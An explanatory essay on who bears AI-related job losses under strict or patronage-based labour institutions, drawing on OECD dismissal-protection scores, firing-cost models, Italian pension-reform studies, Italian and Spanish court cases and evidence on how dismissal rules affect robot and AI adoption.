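# Who Bears AI Job Loss Where Labour Institutions Are Rigid or Clientelist

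## What are rigid and clientelist labour institutions, and how can AI cost someone a job?

Labour institutions are the laws, collective agreements and customs that govern how employers hire and dismiss people, and how people get by between jobs. Economists call these institutions rigid when dismissal is slow or expensive for the employer. Political scientists call them clientelist when jobs or benefits go to people in return for political support. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the work in many office jobs, and these institutions can affect how an employer who needs fewer people chooses whom to keep.

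Two clerks in a hypothetical Milan insurance office enter claims, answer routine letters and check forms for missing details. One has had a permanent contract for twenty years, and the other has a contract that ends in June. The firm installs an AI system that handles most of this work, and the manager decides that one clerk is now enough. If she dismisses the permanent clerk, the firm pays a layoff tax, and it may owe between 6 and 36 months' pay if a court finds the dismissal unfair. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), a survey of the mostly rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes these Italian rules. If the manager lets the other clerk's contract run out, the firm pays neither the tax nor the compensation.

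One job is lost to AI whether the permanent clerk or a colleague loses it, but the consequences depend on who it is. Georgieff notes that older workers are more likely to leave the labour force for good once they lose a job, so a rule that protects the permanent clerk may well prevent the worse of the two losses. The same rule shifts the loss to a colleague whom the AI system made no more replaceable than the clerk.

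Displacement, in the sense used here, is the loss of a job, or of a job that an employer would otherwise have offered, because technology or imports replaced the work. It reaches people by several routes:

- The employer dismisses someone, and the law on notice, severance pay and unfair dismissal applies.
- A temporary contract runs out and the employer offers no new one. In law nobody has dismissed anybody.
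- A clerk retires and the firm leaves the post empty. Economists call this adjustment at the hiring margin. The loser is a person who would have applied, and who may never find out.
- The job survives with shorter hours or lower pay, often because the remaining tasks no longer fill a week.
- The worker moves into informal work, meaning paid work that nobody has registered and that therefore lies outside labour law and social insurance.

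Layoff statistics count dismissals but miss unfilled posts and most expired contracts. Where firms adjust mainly in those ways, a country could lose a lot of work to AI while recording almost no layoffs.

### Dismissal law and the OECD's score

Employment protection is the set of legal rules and costs that employers face when they dismiss workers or use temporary contracts. According to Georgieff, it is meant to prevent arbitrary dismissals and make firms bear some of the cost that dismissals impose on society, such as lost tax revenue and extra spending on benefits.

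The OECD has scored this protection since the early 1990s, on a scale from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). The OECD secretariat reads the statutes, collective agreements and case law itself, and draws on advice from officials and national experts. The score for dismissing one permanent employee is the plain average of four parts: the procedure before notice, the length of notice and amount of severance pay, the legal definition of an unfair dismissal and its remedies, and how easily a worker can bring a claim. A separate score covers collective dismissals, in which a firm lets several people go at about the same time. The overall score for permanent staff combines them:

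overall = 5/7 × individual + 2/7 × collective

So a country that scores 3 for individual dismissals and 4 for collective dismissals would have a combined score of about 3.3. Temporary contracts have a separate score, which gives equal weight to the rules on hiring people for a fixed term, the rules on agency work, and the cost of ending a fixed-term contract.

The sums of money at stake also differ greatly between the two clerks. On average across the OECD, an employee with four years' service gets 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months of severance pay. Georgieff's ratios imply about 2.7 and 3.7 months at twenty years, or roughly six and a half months' pay in all. In every OECD country with data, an employer can let a fixed-term contract expire with few or no restrictions, though Spain and Portugal are among the handful where some severance pay is still due. Ending the contract early is at least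 as hard in most countries as dismissing a permanent employee, so an employer who can wait until June is usually better off waiting.

Where this gap in cost is wide, economists speak of a dual labour market, split between well-protected permanent workers and easily ended temporary ones. The people in protected jobs are the insiders. Outsiders are the temporary, the unemployed and those whom nobody has hired yet. Strict dismissal rules can deepen the split by giving firms a reason to replace permanent contracts with temporary ones, although how firing costs steer an employer's choice is a question with its own evidence. Young people show the pattern most clearly. *Youth employment and temporary contracts in Europe* (2026), a comparison of the 27 EU countries and Britain, *Youth employment and temporary contracts in Europe* (2026)

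 found that temporary work among the young stays segmented even when youth employment rates converge, especially where employment protection is stricter. That is a correlation across countries, and it does not prove that the rules cause the split.

The score has gaps that matter for southern Europe. It leaves out how the courts work, including how long cases take. Georgieff considers the effect of slow courts ambiguous, since delay deters both employers from dismissing workers and workers from suing. The score also doesn't measure whether firms obey the law. Spain already had fairly strict limits on temporary contracts between 2015 and 2021, yet 24% to 27% of its employees were on them. Georgieff attributes this to unclear rules, unions whose members are mostly permanent staff, and temporary workers who have little to gain from a lawsuit. *Critiquing the OECD's Employment Protection Legislation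 Index for individual dismissals* (2021) adds to older doubts about the index's accuracy and points out that EU agencies have relied on it when urging governments to loosen their laws.

### Patronage, informal work and the safety net

Clientelism is the exchange of jobs, benefits or favours for political support. It is called patronage when the favour is a job, usually on the public payroll. Suppose the two clerks from the insurance office worked instead in a town hall, where the mayor's party had given them both their jobs. When AI takes over the form-checking, the mayor may keep whichever clerk's family brings in more votes, whatever their contracts say. The mayor may also keep both, in which case taxpayers pay for both and the town may have no money left to hire applicants without connections. This example is inferred from how patronage works, as direct evidence on AI and patronage is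 scarce.

"Rigid" describes what the rules require of employers, and "clientelist" describes how people with power use the discretion the rules leave them. A country can have one without the other. The Netherlands ranks in the top half of the OECD for protection of permanent staff, but few political scientists would call it a case of patronage politics. In the nineteenth-century United States, a party that won an election gave federal posts to its supporters and dismissed the other party's appointees, with almost no dismissal law to prevent it. Where a country has both, a party can give out jobs that its successors cannot take back.

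These laws don't cover informal workers. A shop bookkeeper paid in cash has no notice period, whatever the country's score, and if the shop replaces the bookkeeper with AI, no agency records the lost job.

How badly a job loss hurts a worker also depends on the safety net, which includes unemployment insurance, pay for workers on reduced hours, cash assistance and help with finding work. How a worker leaves can decide whether they qualify. Georgieff reports that in Greece, Italy and Spain, a worker who resigns or agrees to go normally gets no unemployment benefits, while in France an agreed termination carries the same entitlement as a dismissal. An Italian clerk persuaded to resign therefore bears a loss that a French clerk who left by agreement would share with the insurance fund.

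### What AI exposure measures

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually begin with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance. They score each task on whether AI could do it or speed it up, then average the scores, weighting each task by its importance. Suppose data entry has a weight of 0.5 in a clerk's job, routine letters 0.3 and dealing with upset customers 0.2. If AI can handle the data entry and the letters but not the customers, the clerk's exposure is 0.8. This score doesn't estimate the clerk's chance of losing the job.

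Researchers have taken the task scores from AI experts, the wording of patents and, most recently, language models asked what they could do. The choice of source greatly changes which jobs look most exposed. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the UN's labour agency, compares the indices by their correlation with wages. The correlation is −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates, so low-paid jobs look most at risk, but +0.54 for an index by Felten and colleagues, in which well-paid analytical jobs score highest.

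The ILO researchers also warn against reading any of these indices as forecasts of job loss. The indices rest on fixed lists of today's tasks and leave out whether automation would be profitable at local wages. Cheaper output can also raise demand, and with it employment. The indices omit institutional barriers such as dismissal law too, which is why the two Milan clerks have the same exposure score.

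With that caution, the ILO's 2025 index puts about 25% of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure to generative AI and 3.3% in the highest category, according to Párraga Pérez's (2025) summary in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. Clerical work is among the most exposed. The share of employment with some exposure ranges from 11% in low-income countries to 34% in rich ones, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs*.

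### The countries in figures

Temporary contracts covered 15% to 16% of employees in Italy, Portugal and Spain in 2024, against 12% across the EU countries that belong to the OECD. Many people choose such contracts, so Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, also measures involuntary non-standard employment, which covers workers who are in temporary or part-time jobs against their wishes. According to Eurofound's *Constrained flexibility* (2026), the EU rate fell from a peak of 12.7% in 2015 to 8.8% in 2024, though about half of temporary workers still hold their contracts involuntarily. The country rates below come from Dell'Anna's Euronews article, also titled *Constrained flexibility*.

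| | Temporary share of employees, 2024 (Georgieff) | Involuntary non-standard work (Dell'Anna) | Notable change in OECD score, 2019–2025 (Georgieff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 15–16% | almost 20% | temporary contracts: looser |
| Spain | 15–16% | 17% | temporary contracts: stricter |
| Portugal | 15–16% | above 12% | permanent contracts: stricter |
| Greece | – | above 12% | permanent contracts: looser |
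| EU | 12% (OECD members) | 8.8% | – |

The four southern European countries are moving in different directions. Greece also stands apart on temporary work. In Trading Economics' *Employees with a contract of limited duration (annual average)*, a table of Eurostat data for ages 20 to 64, the Greek share in 2025 was 6.8%, below Italy's 10.6% and the EU's 9.9%. All three figures are lower than the OECD's, apparently because the denominator includes the self-employed. *Employment and working conditions of the most vulnerable workers* (Adăscăliței, Fric and colleagues, 2026) splits job vulnerability into inadequate income, insecurity and lack of workplace rights, and finds that the lack of rights weighed most heavily in Greece. Across the Mediterranean countries as a group, insecurity was the more common problem.

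Differences between age groups within a country are at least as sharp. In Italy, 10.8% of all employees had fixed-term contracts in 2025, compared with 31.3% of those aged 15 to 29 and 49.9% of those under 25, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Employment*. Dismissal law only partly explains insecure work. Eurofound also points to seasonal jobs in tourism, on which Italy, Portugal and Spain rely heavily.

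Two facts cast some doubt on the idea that AI job losses will fall mainly on these outsiders. First, Dell'Anna reports that people in involuntary non-standard work are disproportionately manual workers with only primary schooling. AI exposure, however, is highest in office and professional jobs. Involuntary non-standard work and AI exposure probably overlap most among young graduates and temporary office staff, though this is an inference from separate sets of figures. Second, unemployment has been falling in countries where one might expect it to rise. The OECD put the Italian rate at 5% in May 2026, a record low, and the rate was still falling in Greece, Portugal and Spain. For young people entering work across its member countries, OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) attributes only a limited role to language models so far. Unemployment rates are a poor measure of jobs that firms never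 advertised, but these rates do rule out a large wave of dismissals up to May 2026.

In developing economies, the main divide is between registered and informal work. Household surveys suggest that roughly nine in ten workers are informal in India, a little over half in Mexico and a little under four in ten in Brazil, though definitions vary by country. Brazil pays unemployment insurance to registered employees dismissed without cause, but not to informal workers. Mexico has no unemployment benefits, according to Georgieff. Its law protects permanent employees fairly strictly but does not limit the number of successive fixed-term contracts, so employers can end fixed-term jobs at almost any time and at virtually no cost. A Mexican clerk whose fixed-term contract ends would get neither severance pay nor unemployment benefits.

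## How do dismissal rules decide which worker goes?

For the Milan manager, the two clerks differed mainly in what it would cost to let them go. Economists describe a choice like hers as a set of comparisons between savings and costs. The version here is simplified, and all amounts are for one worker:

- *w* is what the worker costs the firm per year, including the employer's contributions.
- *v* is the yearly value of the work that the worker does. It falls when AI can do part of that work cheaply.
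- *s* is the yearly saving from doing without the worker, so s = w − v.
- *F* is the firing cost. It includes notice, severance pay, any layoff tax, legal fees and the expected cost of losing in court.
- *T* is the number of years for which the firm would otherwise keep paying for a worker it does not need.
- *r* is the discount rate, which makes later savings count for less than earlier ones.
- *q* is the chance, in any given year, that the firm will have to dismiss someone it hires today.

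A firm dismisses a permanent worker only if the discounted saving exceeds the firing cost:

s × [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)] / r > F

A saving of €10,000 a year for three years, discounted at 5%, is worth about €27,200 today. If the dismissal cost F is €45,000, the firm keeps the worker.

For a temporary contract that is about to end, the model sets the firing cost at zero, so the firm lets the contract lapse whenever

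s > 0

An employer can therefore dismiss a temporary clerk to save one euro a year, but the saving from dismissing a permanent colleague has to cover all of F.

Hiring someone permanently means accepting the risk of paying F later. Each year the firm gains v − w and runs a chance q of having to pay F, so it hires only if

v ≥ w + qF

If w = €30,000, F = €45,000 and q = 5%, the applicant's work must be worth at least €32,250 a year. If managers come to think that AI might make the job unnecessary and raise q to 15%, the minimum rises to €36,750, though the applicant is no less able. The model therefore predicts that firms could cut permanent hiring before installing any AI, but nobody has measured this effect here.

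This account of how firms weigh firing costs owes much to Bentolila and Bertola's *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990). They found that such costs reduce dismissals more than they reduce hiring, and slightly raise average employment in the long run. A likely reason, given the inequalities, is that a firm pays F immediately and in full when it dismisses someone, but only risks paying it later when it hires. Bentolila and Bertola also took account of attrition, meaning workers who quit or retire, which shortens T. Where many people leave anyway, a surplus of workers soon disappears and few dismissals are worth their cost.

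Firing costs also affect what insiders can ask for. Lindbeck and Snower's (2000) survey of their own theory, *Insiders versus Outsiders*, attributes incumbents' stronger position to the cost of replacing them: hiring, training, firing, and insiders' ability to punish outsiders who offer to work for less. A firing cost high enough to keep out a cheaper worker may not keep out much cheaper software. If an unemployed clerk offered to do a permanent clerk's job for €4,000 a year less, the offer would be worth about €30,900 to the firm over ten years at a 5% discount rate. That is less than F, so the firm would turn it down. An AI system that did the same job for €5,000 a year would save €25,000 a year and repay F within two years.

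Olivier Blanchard and Augustin Landier's 2002 study of French fixed-term contracts considers what happens when a government makes temporary contracts easier to use but leaves F on permanent ones unchanged. When a temporary contract ends, the firm must either make the worker permanent, and risk having to pay F, or let them go. A worker whose output covers w but not w + qF will be replaced by another temporary worker, even if they have done the job well. Blanchard and Landier concluded that the French reforms had raised turnover among the young without shortening their unemployment by much. If AI raises q, fewer temporary workers will produce enough to be made permanent.

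### A hundred clerks and an AI system

An office employs 100 clerks who all do the same work and cost €30,000 a year each. Seventy are permanent, and five of them retire every year. The other thirty have temporary contracts that end within the year. The expected cost of dismissing a clerk, F, is €45,000, assuming a certain payment of six months' pay and an even chance of a 24-month award in court. The office installs an AI system and needs twenty fewer clerks.

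With firing this costly, the office leaves the five retirees' posts empty and lets fifteen temporary contracts lapse. If firing were free, the office would have no reason to consider contract type when choosing which fifteen of the remaining 95 clerks to dismiss, and about ten of the fifteen would be permanent.

| | Firing costs €45,000 | Firing is free |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees' posts left empty | 5 | 5 |
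| Temporary contracts that lapse | 15 | about 5 |
| Permanent clerks dismissed | 0 | about 10 |

The office loses twenty jobs with or without the firing cost. The cost shifts about ten of those losses from permanent clerks to temporary ones, but it doesn't help the five people who would have applied for the retirees' posts.

With twenty surplus clerks, the office never has to compare a saving with F, because retirements and expiring contracts can cover up to 35 posts in the first year. If a better system removes the need for fifty clerks, all thirty temporary clerks leave, five permanent clerks retire, and fifteen permanent clerks are left with too little to do. The office could wait, since five more will retire in each of the next three years. Dismissing five clerks now would save three years of surplus pay for each of them, dismissing another five would save two years each, and dismissing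 the last five would save one year each.

How many of the fifteen the office dismisses depends on s. If a surplus clerk can still do other work worth €18,000 a year, s is €12,000. If AI leaves nothing useful for the clerk to do, s is the full €30,000.

| Yearly saving per surplus clerk | Worth over three years | Over two years | Over one year | Permanent clerks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12,000 | €32,700 | €22,300 | €11,400 | 0 |
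| €20,000 | €54,500 | €37,200 | €19,000 | 5 |
| €30,000 | €81,700 | €55,800 | €28,600 | 10 |

The first five dismissals become worthwhile once s passes about €16,500. Dismissal law can therefore protect permanent staff quite well while AI does part of their job, but much less well once AI does nearly all of it, and by then every temporary clerk has already gone.

The example assumes that temporary and permanent staff do the same work and that F is the same for every permanent clerk. If the temporary staff greet visitors and the permanent staff process forms, dismissing the temporary staff does not reduce a surplus of form processors. In practice F grows with service, so the cheapest permanent clerks to dismiss are usually those who joined most recently, and many of them are young. Whether firing costs also change how much AI a firm buys is a separate question.

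### When older staff could not retire

Retirement matters in this example because it lets the office shrink without paying F. In December 2011, during a debt crisis, Italy's government raised the pension requirements for many workers, by up to six years for some, with less than a month's warning. Firms that had counted on these workers retiring had to keep them. AI had no part in this, but the reform offers a test of who loses when a firm has too many staff and cannot easily dismiss the older ones.

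Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen (2021), in *In medio stat victus*, used social security records for about 80,000 private firms with more than 15 employees to identify workers who could have retired under the old rules but not under the new ones. About 27,000 firms had at least one such worker. The researchers compared how employment changed in firms with more and fewer of these workers. Firms that were shrinking before the reform had often stopped hiring and so already had older staff, which could have distorted the comparison. To account for this, the researchers controlled for each firm's share of older workers, predicted from death rates among people aged 55 to 64 in the same region and industry. Simpler estimates without this control gave similar results.

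Between 2011 and 2012, each additional worker who had to stay went with:

- 0.7 fewer employees aged 30 to 55
- 0.2 fewer employees under 30
- 0.2 more employees over 55, presumably because some of the older workers found other ways out, such as disability benefits

Total employment in the firm fell by about 0.7. The fall among the young was smaller when the researchers counted only permanent staff. They point out that an employer can in effect lay off a young temporary worker at no cost by not making the contract permanent, which is the s > 0 case above. The data show only how many people of each age a firm employed, so the researchers cannot tell fewer hires from more departures.

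*Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effects on layoffs and hiring separately. It follows Italian firms with 10 to 200 workers from 2009 to 2015 and compares those whose near-retirement staff faced long retirement delays with those whose staff faced short ones. A delay of roughly one year raised layoffs among other employees by 10% and cut hiring by 1.8%. In absolute terms the hiring effect was larger, at about 0.10 fewer hires per firm per year against 0.05 more layoffs. The layoffs complicate any simple account in which protected workers are safe, because firms dismissed people when their surplus staff grew, despite strict dismissal law.

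Among workers who kept their jobs, Bianchi and colleagues found that younger coworkers' wages grew 2.5% more slowly per year, relative to their earlier growth. *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021), an NBER summary of the same research, reports that a one-year delay in managers' retirement cut promotions to manager by nearly half. Wage losses were largest for coworkers over 55 who were not yet close to retirement, and there was no significant loss for those aged 35 or under. Nearly all of the wage effect came from firms that were shrinking before the reform, and there was none at fast-growing firms.

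Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about jobs in *Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes*. They studied firms with at least 50 employees and found that a 10% rise in older workers brought 1.8% more young workers and 1.3% more middle-aged ones. Output rose in step, and labour costs per worker did not change. They attribute this to older staff having skills that are hard to replace and that make younger colleagues more useful. They think their results differ from those of Boeri's team mainly because they measured delayed retirements against the firm's total workforce, which they consider a better gauge of the economic shock. Differences in firm size may also matter.

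Looking at whole local labour markets avoids the question of which firms to include. *Does a Higher Retirement Age Reduce Youth Employment?* (Bertoni and Brunello, 2020) estimated that for every 1,000 older workers the reform kept in work, 273 fewer young people had jobs locally. Badalyan's *Crowded Career Ladders?* studied a German reform that raised women's early retirement age by at least three years. It found fewer promotions and fewer outside hires among younger coworkers. The middle-aged lost most, as in Boeri's results.

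The studies support the model only in part. When older staff stay longer, other workers in small and shrinking firms lose jobs or prospects, though the local estimate is well below one job lost for each older worker who stays. Workers in large firms may lose nothing. The evidence does not show that the young are the main losers inside firms. Shrinking firms are probably the better guide to the effects of AI, because an office that needs fewer clerks has few new posts to offer anyone. That is an inference, and the reform also took effect during a deep recession, when any firm with surplus staff was short of cash.

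### What the law asks of the employer

So far F has been a single number. In court it depends on whether the employer had a lawful reason and can prove it.

Italian law allows dismissal for a "justified objective reason", meaning one unrelated to the worker's conduct. Rosati (2026), in *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale entra nel licenziamento*, traces the rule to article 3 of a 1966 statute, which covers reasons connected with production and the organisation of work. The employer must prove that the business need is real, that it caused this particular dismissal, and that the firm had no other post for the worker. This last requirement is known as *repêchage*, and since 2016 Italy's highest ordinary court has placed the burden of proving it wholly on the employer. Because nobody can prove directly that a vacancy did not exist, courts accept indirect proof, such as evidence that all posts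 were filled at the time and that the firm hired nobody for a reasonable period afterwards.

The remedy for an unlawful dismissal depends on what the employer failed to prove. Simoncini (2025), in *Licenziamento per giustificato motivo oggettivo e obbligo di repêchage*, reads two 2024 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court as allowing a worker to get the job back if the stated reason for dismissal did not exist. If the reason was real but the employer neglected to look for another post for the worker, the worker gets money instead. In June 2025 the same court struck down the limit of six months' pay on compensation in small firms, according to the journal *Lavoro e previdenza oggi* (2025). This raised the potential cost of unlawful dismissal for small firms, which had previously faced the lowest cost.

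Spain allows objective dismissal for economic, technical, organisational or production-related reasons. An economic reason concerns the finances of the whole firm, while a technical one concerns changes in its tools and does not require losses. A lawful objective dismissal costs the employer 20 days' pay per year of service, up to 12 months' pay. If a court finds the dismissal unfair, the employer can normally choose between taking the worker back and paying 33 days' pay per year of service, up to 24 months' pay.

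An employer who lets a fixed-term contract lapse doesn't have to show that the AI system works, that the firm needed it or that every other post was full.

### The designer in Rome and the accounts clerk in Las Palmas

In 2025 an Italian case drew wide attention as the country's first dismissal caused by AI, but the employer was also in financial crisis. The cybersecurity company hired a graphic designer in March 2022 and dismissed her in May 2023. By then it had lost its investors, was facing eviction for unpaid rent and had begun a formal procedure for firms in crisis. It decided to keep its software and threat-analysis work and cut back on design and marketing. The marketing manager testified that he had started using AI tools as the company shrank, because they gave good quality, saved money and sped up the work. He gradually took over more of the designer's tasks.

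The Tribunale di Roma (2025) rejected the designer's claim. The judge heard the case on 18 September and issued her reasons on 19 November, which is why commentators give two different dates. She found the crisis proven and no other post suitable for the designer, since the remaining jobs called for software developers and threat analysts. The designer had suggested web design, but the judge accepted evidence that the designer lacked the skills for it. By February 2024 the designer had a permanent design job elsewhere, so she had dropped her request to return.

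Bellini and Nigro (2026), in *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale*, stress that the judge accepted the reorganisation, including its use of AI, as genuine. But the ruling rested mainly on the company's crisis, so the judge did not have to decide whether a healthy company may dismiss a designer merely because software is cheaper.

Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, regards the ruling as a routine application of settled principles but objects to the principles. He argues that the duty to look for another post is too weak when automation removes the work, and that the law should oblige employers to retrain people. Such a duty would have helped the designer only if the company could have afforded to retrain her as a developer. It would also raise F for permanent staff without raising the cost of letting temporary contracts expire, so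 the model suggests that it would push more of the loss onto temporary workers.

Italy's new AI statute, in force since October 2025, doesn't fill this gap. As Manfredini and Ryolo (2026) explain in *Uso di intelligenza artificiale e informativa a dipendenti e sindacato*, it requires employers to tell workers in writing when AI influences decisions about hiring, managing or ending their employment. That covers a firm that uses AI to help choose whom to dismiss, but not a manager who gives a designer's tasks to an image generator.

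The Spanish case is older and involved simpler software. In March 2019 a hotel management company in the Canary Islands dismissed an accounts clerk who had worked there since 2006. It had bought a program that read payment letters, matched payments to invoices and sent reminders to customers who owed money. The program was far less advanced than today's AI, using fixed rules and text recognition. According to the company's dismissal letter, the program cost €12,900 a year and the clerk cost €28,412. Her section shrank from nine people to six, because the company dismissed her and a colleague on the same day and a third person had taken early retirement.

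The Juzgado de lo Social Nº 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria (2019), a labour court of first instance, found the dismissal unfair because the company had not proved its case. The company said the program was doing 70% of the clerk's two main tasks, but the program handled only seven of about 500 customers, though the largest ones. The timings came from a consultant's slide presentation with no underlying data, so the clerk could not challenge them.

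That would have been enough to decide the case, but the judge also argued that automation replaces the worker with a tool, whereas the law on technical reasons refers to a change in the tools a worker uses. He added that a cheaper form of dismissal meant for exceptional situations cannot cover something that might affect 35% of all jobs, a figure he took from forecasts made in the 2010s. On this reading, a firm with no difficulties may not use the cheaper dismissal just to become more competitive.

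Jurado Segovia (2020), in *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)*, criticises this as a restrictive reading that would confine such dismissals to firms in trouble. The criticism has some force, because the judge acknowledged that Spain's Supreme Court had accepted better efficiency as a sufficient reason in 2006, and that a 2012 reform had removed the word "necessity" from the statute. He relied instead on a dissenting opinion from 2006. The part of his ruling about missing evidence is much harder to dispute, and it shows that employers need to keep records of what the software does.

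The clerk's win in court added modestly to the cost of her dismissal. The judge ordered the company to take her back or pay €28,305, less what it had already paid her. A lawful dismissal would have cost about €14,700 under the 20-day formula, so losing in court added roughly €13,600, which is less than six months of the cost of employing her. Even if the program had replaced only her, and its whole price were counted against her post, the company would have saved about €15,500 a year, enough to cover the full award in under two years.

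## Do strict dismissal rules slow automation or encourage it?

The hotel company in Las Palmas bought its payment program first and paid for the clerk's dismissal afterwards. A more cautious employer would add up both costs before buying, and economists disagree about whether dismissal costs discourage or encourage automation. They reduce the gain from labour-saving technology, but they also make permanent staff a riskier choice than machines.

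### A wholesaler and a packaging plant

A hypothetical wholesaler in Turin employs ten permanent invoicing clerks at €30,000 a year each. An AI system could do the work of four of them. It costs €250,000 to install and €20,000 a year to run, and it will be out of date in four years. If dismissals were free, the wholesaler would save €100,000 a year after running costs and be €150,000 ahead after four years, ignoring discounting. If each dismissal costs €45,000, as in the earlier firing-cost model, dismissing the four clerks costs €180,000. The wholesaler would then lose €30,000 overall, so it doesn't buy the system.

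The answer may be different two years later. Suppose two clerks have retired and the wholesaler has filled their posts with temporary staff. It now has to dismiss only two permanent clerks, at a cost of €90,000, and the same system brings a gain of €60,000. The firing cost has delayed the purchase and moved two of the four job losses onto temporary workers.

A hypothetical packaging plant near Valencia has high orders one year and low orders the next. In busy years it needs one extra packer, who costs €30,000. A robot would cost €16,000 a year to finance whether or not it runs, plus €4,000 for power and maintenance in a busy year. Over busy and slow years, the robot would cost an average of €18,000 a year.

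The packer costs the plant €30,000 a year and the robot costs €20,000. If the plant could hire the packer for busy years only, the average cost would be €15,000 a year, and it would choose the packer. If the law makes it keep the packer through the slack years as well, it would choose the robot. With steady orders, the plant would need the packer every year, so it would buy the robot regardless of the law. In this example, dismissal rules change the decision only because demand swings, and the plant would have no reason to buy the robot if it could easily hire the packer on a temporary contract.

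The plant's choice fits Presidente's (2017) argument in *Labor Services At Will* that firms can switch a machine off in a slump without paying wages or social contributions. He adds that a firm that fears the cost of dismissal may automate work instead of hiring anyone to do it. Nobody loses an existing job in that case, but the firm never offers a job that it otherwise would have.

### The evidence from robots

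*Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) compares 18 European countries and the United States. It scores each country's 2006 dismissal law from 0 to 1 on nine provisions, then measures how many robots eight industries outside services had added by 2016. The average rose from 6.7 to 12.7 robots, apparently per thousand workers. The estimates imply that, in an industry with a typical amount of capital, a country with dismissal law one standard deviation stricter added 2.7 to 4.4 fewer robots, depending on the controls.

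The link was weaker in industries with a lot of capital relative to sales, and in the most capital-intensive industries it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Traverso and colleagues suggest that bargaining power explains this. A few workers who are hard to dismiss can stop an expensive plant, which gives the owner a reason to automate their jobs. This effect was larger in 2011–2016 than in the five years before, possibly because newer robots were better substitutes for people. If so, strict rules could eventually encourage automation overall.

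The comparison may not show cause and effect. Dismissal laws barely changed over the decade, so it relies on differences between 19 countries that also differ in many other ways.

Presidente, by contrast, found that stricter dismissal protection increased robot investment, most of all in sectors with volatile growth. He used data on robot shipments to 14 countries and 18 sectors. Because governments reformed their dismissal laws at different times, he could compare sectors before and after a reform with the same sectors in countries that had not reformed.

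The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Presidente's method removes each country's average level of robot investment, so it is best suited to comparing volatile and stable sectors under the same law. A country with strict dismissal rules could have fewer robots overall and still concentrate them in the sectors where inflexible staffing costs most. Both studies find that the law's effect depends heavily on the industry.

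### When governments loosened temporary contracts

Most of Europe's reforms since 2000 concerned temporary workers. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied five countries that sharply relaxed their rules on temporary workers between 2000 and 2016 (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden). They used an event study, which tracks an outcome before and after each reform and compares it with the same outcome in countries that did not reform. Their outcome data came from a Europe-wide survey of manufacturers with at least ten employees, which records new products separately from new production processes.

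After the reforms, the share of innovating firms that introduced new products rose by 10 percentage points, a 15% increase. The share that changed only their processes fell by 10 points, a 35% drop. Total innovation barely changed. Manera and Uccioli treat process innovation as a rough measure of cutting labour costs, since 80% of innovators for whom that was an important aim had introduced a new process, compared with 48% of those for whom it was irrelevant. Their explanation, similar to the packaging plant's calculation, is that firms gain less from making permanent staff more productive once they can use temporary staff to absorb a slump.

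Because the study follows changes in the law, it shows their effect on firms' choices more directly than a comparison of countries does. But it covers only five reforms, and it provides little evidence on dismissing permanent staff because those rules hardly changed. Many new processes, such as better delivery software, also replace no workers. In the comparison by Traverso and colleagues, countries with stricter rules on temporary contracts also added fewer robots, though that result was less robust. The findings seem to depend at least as much on whether researchers follow reforms or compare countries as on which contracts they study.

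### The evidence from AI

So far, the only evidence on how dismissal rules affect AI adoption comes from comparisons between countries and industries. The best known is in Erik Canton's European Commission working paper *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (April 2026). In its model, firms must reorganise work to adopt AI, and the cost of restructuring raises the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be profitable. Some adopters then hire and others shrink, while very productive large firms may not adopt at all.

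*Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* (Canton, 2026) reports that stricter protection against collective dismissal was associated with less use of AI in a 2025 survey of nearly 15,000 firms in Europe and beyond. A one-unit rise in the measure of protection went with a 9.5 percentage point lower probability of using AI, after controlling for productivity, sector, size, exports and how easily firms said they could find skilled staff. There was no significant link for cloud computing, which firms can usually add without moving staff around. The gap between countries was much wider among large firms than among small and medium-sized ones.

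Digital security had almost the same negative link with strict dismissal laws as AI (9.9 points), although installing security software rarely requires a firm to reorganise its workforce. Some other feature of countries with strict laws may therefore explain part of the AI result too.

Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, controlled for such national features by comparing industries within each country. They covered 24 industries in 15 EU countries, including Italy, Spain and Greece, from 2021 to 2025. Industries where workers change jobs most often used fewer kinds of AI in countries with strict dismissal rules. The link between strict rules and whether firms in these industries used any AI at all was not statistically significant. Strict rules may therefore discourage firms less from trying AI than from reorganising their work around it.

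Dismissal law may affect the adoption of AI differently from that of robots. A robot usually takes over one station on a production line, whereas an office AI system can change what a whole department does, which makes restructuring more expensive. But a firm that pays for AI by subscription can cut back even more easily than a plant can switch off a robot. The evidence so far suggests that restructuring costs matter more than this flexibility, though nobody has yet tracked AI use before and after a reform of dismissal law.

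### Why southern Europe uses less AI

Eurostat counts the firms with at least ten employees that use AI. Its 2025 figures for the Nordic countries and the EU, and the upper limit for Greece, are in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The German and Spanish rates are from Il Sole 24 Ore, and the Italian rate is from Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). National statistics offices have published newer figures for Spain, in INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas*, and for Portugal, reported in Executive Digest's *Número de empresas que usam inteligência artificial sobe para 19,6% em 2026* (2026).

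| | Firms using AI, 2025 | Firms using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42.0% | – |
| Finland | 37.8% | – |
| Sweden | 35.0% | – |
| Germany | 26% | – |
| Spain | 20.3% | 33.6% |
| EU | 20.0% | – |
| Italy | 16.4% | – |
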